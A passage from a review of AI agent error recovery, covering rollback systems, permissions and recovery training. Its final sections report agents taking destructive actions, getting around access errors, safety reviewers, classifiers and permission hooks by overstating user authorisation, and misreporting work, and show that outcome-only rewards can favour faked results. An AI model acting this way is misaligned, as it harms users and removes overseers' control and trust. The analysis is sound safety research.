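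The benchmark probably favours rewinding, because many of its tasks include steps that are hard to reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent completed only four more of the 89 tasks, raising its success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. In both tests, the agent also learned from an outside checker that its work was wrong, and ordinary use often lacks such a checker. The study does not report how much time or storage the checkpoints require.

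AgentRewind restores only the project folder. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, and it doesn't save running processes, which tools such as CRIU can do. If the project folder is itself a Git repository, a rewind restores the files but doesn't change the Git history, so commits from the abandoned attempt remain.

A full rewind can also create a new mismatch between the conversation and the outside world. Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint, emails a customer and then rewinds. The restored conversation doesn't mention the email, so the agent may send it again. The note needs to list every outside action since the checkpoint, and generating that list automatically from the harness's log would be safer than relying on the model's memory. The harness should also keep any idempotency keys.

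### Compensating actions

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply an idea from 1980s database research, the saga, to systems of several agents. A saga pairs each step T with a compensating step C. If step j fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

In one travel example, an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then a train. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees, so the cancellations don't fully restore the starting position.

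The formula also leaves out step j itself, on the assumption that a failed step had no effect. That may be wrong after a timeout, because the train booking may have gone through, and the system would then cancel everything except the train. The system has to find out what the failed step did before it compensates for the others.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four scheduling puzzles, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. They compared it with models including Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, and described the mistakes in individual schedules. They didn't measure a recovery rate or overhead, and no agent had to cancel a real booking. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models lose track of constraints and past events than it is evidence that compensation works.

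### Holding back what can't be undone

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with holding back. Their system treats a call according to the kind of effect it has:

- **Reversible effects**, such as a refundable booking, happen immediately. Atomix records how to reverse them.
- **Bufferable effects**, such as a local file write, wait in a private staging area.
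- **Irreversible effects**, such as an email, wait until the whole group of actions is ready to commit.

If an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then writes a confirmation email, Atomix makes the bookings but holds the email. If one booking fails, it cancels the others and discards the email. When several agents share a resource, Atomix also waits for earlier work on that resource to finish, and makes an agent retry if another agent has changed the data it read.

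The researchers tested the gate on emails that the system should not have sent, because a step had failed or the agent had abandoned that plan, for example. Each method had 500 attempts:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with email mislabelled | 300 |
| Atomix, with email labelled correctly | 0 |

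Two older database methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for the email tool. Every method delivered all 500 emails it should have sent.

For ordinary recovery, Atomix was no better than checkpoint replay. With GPT-4.1 on customer-service tasks and a 30% chance of a fault on each call, agents finished 57% of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% with checkpoint replay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without protection, they finished none. Atomix added about 7 microseconds per step, negligible next to a tool call that takes at least 50 milliseconds.

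All of this depends on correct labels, and a shell is hard to label because the same tool can list a folder or use `curl` to delete a storage volume, as happened at PocketOS. The harness therefore has to classify each command rather than the tool. Holding back irreversible actions also can't guarantee that they all succeed together. If Atomix releases two emails and the second fails to send, it can't recall the first.

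Cordon holds back nearly everything an agent does until the task ends. Commands run on a copy of the project folder, and messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the file changes and the outbox together, which can reveal problems that no single call shows. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Each step is reasonable, but together they could expose the key.

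The task could continue after a Cordon rollback in all 15 trials of the scripted failures that Git could not recover from. The median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. The failed step, rollback and check together took 179 milliseconds, compared with about 100 to 111 for the Git methods, because Cordon does more work before anything fails. Cordon also copies the project folder before each command, so commands will start more slowly in large projects.

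In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harm was done. Its designers wrote those workflows around the risks that Cordon targets, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles other risks. When the designers approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon and 25.6 seconds without it. Approval will probably take longer if the user is away from the screen.

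Reviewing actions before they run can lower an agent's success rate if the reviewer is poor. Zhuang and colleagues had a small model approve or block each action, and GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's barely changed. Reviewing only the actions that the harness can't undo would give the reviewer fewer chances to block useful work.

### What remains irreversible

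Some effects can't be rolled back. Nobody can make a recipient forget an email or make a leaked password secret again. A refund returns the money, but Li still counts the extra charge as a duplicate because it happened. Data is also permanently lost if the agent deletes it from a system that the harness doesn't save.

An agent's permissions limit how much it can damage, and separate backups limit how much of that damage is permanent. Suppose an agent wipes a database at 3 p.m. If its credentials only give it access to a test copy, the company loses some test data. If they give it access to the live database and the last backup ran at midnight, the company can lose 15 hours of orders. If the same credentials also let it delete the backups, the company can lose everything. A backup therefore needs to be somewhere the agent has no permission to change, which rules out a second folder on the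 same disk if the agent can write to the whole disk.

Patil and colleagues suggest matching permissions to the harm a user can accept. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address but give it no access to their bank, or let it read email but not send any. It is hard to work out the smallest set of permissions that a task needs. A model can suggest one for almost any task but may get it wrong. A list that people prepare in advance is safer, but it takes work for every new kind of task. Mohammadi and colleagues also recommend using minimal permissions with Atomix, because Atomix can't control calls that bypass it.

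Backups help only with lost or damaged data. If an agent publishes a customer list, restoring a backup won't make the list private again, so the leak has to be prevented by denying the agent access to the list or the means to publish it.

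## Training models to recover from tool errors

Permissions, checkpoints and better error messages change the program around the model. Developers can also train the model to respond better when a tool fails, either by showing it examples of good repairs or by rewarding repairs that work. Researchers have mostly tested this on open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The companies behind the strongest models publish more about how their finished models behave than about how they trained them.

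### Why clean runs teach little about repair

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded runs. If a developer keeps only runs in which every command worked, the training data contains no examples of what a good agent does after an error such as "No such file or directory".

Keeping every successful run is less restrictive than keeping only error-free runs, because many successful runs, including most of those that Zhao and colleagues annotated, contain errors that the agent repaired. But it still drops every run that failed because the agent couldn't repair an error, so the hardest repairs will be rare in the data.

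*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu et al., 2025) measured how training on successful runs affects recovery from tool failures, using ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require API calls. The training raised the recovery rate, the share of tool failures a model recovers from, by 27 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 for Gemma 3 12B. It made almost no difference for AM-Thinking V1 and lowered the rate by 4 points for Qwen2.5 14B.

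### PALADIN: supervised training on injected errors

To get examples of repair, Vuddanti and colleagues broke ToolBench runs on purpose. They inserted an error based on ToolScan's seven types, cut the run off at that point, and had GPT-5 write a continuation that dealt with the error. This gave them more than 50,000 runs. The training objective puts extra weight on the repairs:

L = L_SFT + λ L_rec

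The first term is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the text of a successful run. The second term, weighted by λ, applies the same penalty only to text that follows a tag marking a repair.

The finished agent also has a list of more than 55 errors with a response to each. When a tool fails, the agent finds the most similar error and follows the listed response. For example, it should stop and report the problem after an HTTP 401 (invalid credentials). After a 500, it should retry with increasingly long waits and give up after three or four attempts.

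With both the training and the list, Gemma's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86% (the main results table gives 89.68%). The table below shows their effects separately. In the "responses only" column, a second model checked each call and the agent chose from prepared responses, apparently without recovery training.

| Model | Original model | Clean runs only | Recovery training only | Responses only | Training and list |
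|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 63.4% | 79.8% |

For all four models, a list of prepared responses alone worked better than recovery training alone. With Llama, recovery training alone did no better than training on clean runs. A developer who can't retrain a model could therefore get much of the benefit by adding prepared responses to the harness.

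GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that listed the expected responses. The scores therefore partly measure how closely an agent follows GPT-5's idea of a good repair. Some of the listed responses are also risky. The listed response to a timeout is to retry with increasing delays and to distinguish a failed connection from a missing reply, but it doesn't include checking whether the call has side effects.

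### Reinforcement learning from a model's own errors

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several attempts at one task and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + δ)

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A positive Aᵢ makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, Aᵢ is about 1.7 for the passing attempts and about −0.6 for the others. If all 16 fail, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A negative Aᵢ discourages the actions in a failed attempt but doesn't identify actions that would have worked.

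Reinforcement learning can improve a model's ability to repair failed tool calls, even without exercises designed to teach it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after such training at 191 identical points where a tool call had just failed. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original. The test covers only that next action, so it doesn't measure how many tasks the model went on to finish.

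Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, added practice in repair:

1. The model attempts a tool call, and a program compares it with the known correct call.
2. If the call is wrong, the model gets an error message. For a badly formatted call, the message is a fixed one. For other mistakes, a second model writes it, with instructions not to give away the correct call.
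3. The model makes several new attempts with the failed call and the message in front of it, and training favours those closest to the correct call.

On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, Qwen3-8B scored 28.75% before training, 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. Fission-GRPO improved error recovery by an average of 5.7 points over GRPO. Using one generic message for every error lowered the score to 44.00%, so most of the 4-point gain over GRPO depended on specific messages. Fission-GRPO also stayed 2 to 5 points ahead of GRPO when both had the same number of training updates.

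This method can teach a model to fix its arguments, but not to wait out a transient error or stop after a permanent one, because the answer to every exercise is a corrected call.

### How ReTerm turns failed runs into practice

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, applied the idea to whole terminal tasks in October 2026. They argue that errors inserted by hand may differ from those an agent really makes. They therefore started from failed runs by Qwen3.5-9B, the model they were training:

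1. The model attempts each task several times inside a virtual machine. When an attempt ends, the system saves a snapshot of the machine and only then runs the task's tests, so the tests leave no trace in the snapshot.
2. If the attempt failed, the system restores the snapshot and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes over. It sees the task and the full history of the attempt and knows that the attempt failed, but it doesn't see the test results.
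3. Its instructions are to inspect what the attempt left behind, reread the task's requirements, work out what went wrong, and decide what to keep, repair or discard.
4. Filters keep only repairs that pass the tests, have well-formed tool calls, break none of the task's rules and don't loop.

This produced about 10,000 repairs. Xie and colleagues used 6,000 for supervised training and drew the reinforcement learning tasks from the other 4,000. In the supervised stage, the model is shown its own failed attempt but learns to reproduce only the stronger model's continuation. It also gets a much shorter prompt than the stronger model did, so that it doesn't learn to depend on detailed instructions.

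During reinforcement learning, each update uses eight ordinary tasks and two repair tasks, with 16 attempts at each. If any attempt at an ordinary task fails, the system saves the history and environment state of one failed attempt as a new repair task. Repair tasks go into a queue and the newest are used first, so that they match the mistakes the model currently makes. The reward depends only on whether the final state passes the tests.

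### What ReTerm gained

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.2% |
| Supervised training on repairs | 25.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.0% |
| ReTerm | 34.8% |

The gap between ReTerm and ordinary GRPO is about six of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which could be chance. The gain over the original model is more convincing because it also appears on other benchmarks. The score rose from 45.2% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 44.2% to 60.6% on OpenThoughts-TBLite, another set of terminal tasks. In three harnesses not used in ReTerm's training, the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 6.7 to 12.4 points. TMax-9B, a terminal agent of the same size, scored 27.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

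Better recovery can't explain all of this improvement. ReTerm's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest that needs no tools, rose from 73.3% to 93.3%, so the training seems to have improved the model's reasoning more generally. The comparison also doesn't include a version given supervised training on DeepSeek's clean solutions to the same tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the model gained from the repairs and how much from imitating a stronger model.

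To see which errors the agents recovered from, Xie and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash audit complete first attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and then checked its labels by hand. The auditor saw the task, the agent's actions, the outputs and the test results. It looked for five kinds of error:

- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands the task or chooses a wrong approach.
- **Tool use.** The agent runs an invalid command, uses bad arguments or leaves out a necessary operation.
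- **Implementation.** The code, configuration or other output is faulty.
- **Verification.** The agent misses a problem because its check was absent, inadequate or misread.
- **Resource management.** The agent wastes time or steps, or leaves processes running that get in its way.

For each kind, the auditor chose "recovered", "unresolved", "no error" or "uncertain". "Recovered" required evidence of the error, the correction and the correction working.

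ReTerm recovered from all five kinds of error more often than the original model and the GRPO version did. It recovered more than 32% of the time only from tool-use errors. These may already have been the easiest to repair before training, so the higher rate doesn't show that training helped most with them. Xie and colleagues don't rank the gains in their written analysis.

The audit rules also favour any model that solves more tasks, because the auditor is not allowed to label an error "unresolved" in a run that passed. Part of the higher recovery rate may therefore just reflect the higher pass rate.

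The case studies show more clearly what changed, although the researchers selected them. In one, an agent had to start a virtual machine reachable on port 2222, but an earlier copy of the machine still occupied that port. The GRPO version kept relaunching the machine with different processor and network settings and got the same error. ReTerm found the process holding the port, killed it and started the machine.

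In another case, a test script exited with code 0 but printed no test result. The GRPO version treated this as a pass and submitted its work. ReTerm spent about 30 turns inspecting the files and rerunning the script, then inferred that the script might have tested nothing. It opened the page in a browser and found that its solution didn't work.

### Tests on unfamiliar faults

None of the three recovery methods has clear results showing whether a model trained on some kinds of fault can handle others. Researchers could test this by training a model on timeouts and renamed parameters, then using fault injection, as Kraishan did, to give it plausible wrong values.

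PALADIN comes closest, with a test set of errors that are missing from the lookup list and that Vuddanti and colleagues describe as unseen in training. But the recovery rates they report for this test match their main results for all four models, so the figures may not come from a separate test.

Zhang and colleagues tested Fission-GRPO on customer-service tasks with unfamiliar tools. Qwen3-8B did better in all five settings when trained with Fission-GRPO than with ordinary GRPO. ReTerm's tests covered new harnesses and new kinds of task. Neither study held out a type of fault from training.

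Recovery skills may not transfer widely between types of error. Duan and colleagues studied runs in which a website or desktop agent had already recovered from one error. The agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This is weak evidence about training, because it concerns experience within a single run. Some types of error are also easier than others, so an agent that recovers from one easy error will probably recover from the next one of that type.

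### What a reward for the final result can teach

ReTerm filters only the stronger model's repairs for broken rules. During reinforcement learning, an attempt that passes the tests earns the same reward whether or not it broke a rule.

The incentive is worse when the right response is to stop. Suppose a task needs an access token the agent lacks. In 15 of 16 attempts, the agent reports this and stops. In the remaining attempt, it invents data that happens to pass the tests. Under the GRPO formula, the attempt with invented data gets an advantage of nearly 4, and each honest report gets about −0.25. Training would then make the model less likely to report the problem.

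The ReTerm and Fission-GRPO results don't include a measure of honesty, so they don't show whether this happens in practice. Vuddanti and colleagues measured false claims of success, which fell from 71% of failures to about 17% for Gemma with PALADIN. But PALADIN used supervised examples, some of which teach the agent to stop and report, so this result is weak evidence of how rewarding the final outcome affects honesty.

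### Tests of destructive actions and honest reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of tests placed the models in workplace applications, such as email and project management, and gave them ambiguous instructions that made harmful mistakes likely. In two other sets, each run began just after something had blocked the agent, and the figures are for maximum reasoning effort.

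| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, without rules on when to ask the user | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with those rules | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tried to get past a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an access error or similar warning | 64% | 19% |

The last row matters most for recovery training because an agent that has learned to find another route after an error will sometimes treat a deliberate restriction as an obstacle to work around. These cases were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products.

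On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention the missing tool in its final message. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but it also changed the pre-training data and the grading. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to any one change.

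Claude models have shown related problems. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internals suggests that the model recognised these actions as transgressive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which that model was asked to end one evaluation and shut down every user's evaluations, despite warnings to be careful.

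Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false claims of completed tasks than with earlier models. It also describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, the model was trying to finish the user's task. A broken permission hook is a tool failure, and the safe response is to report it.
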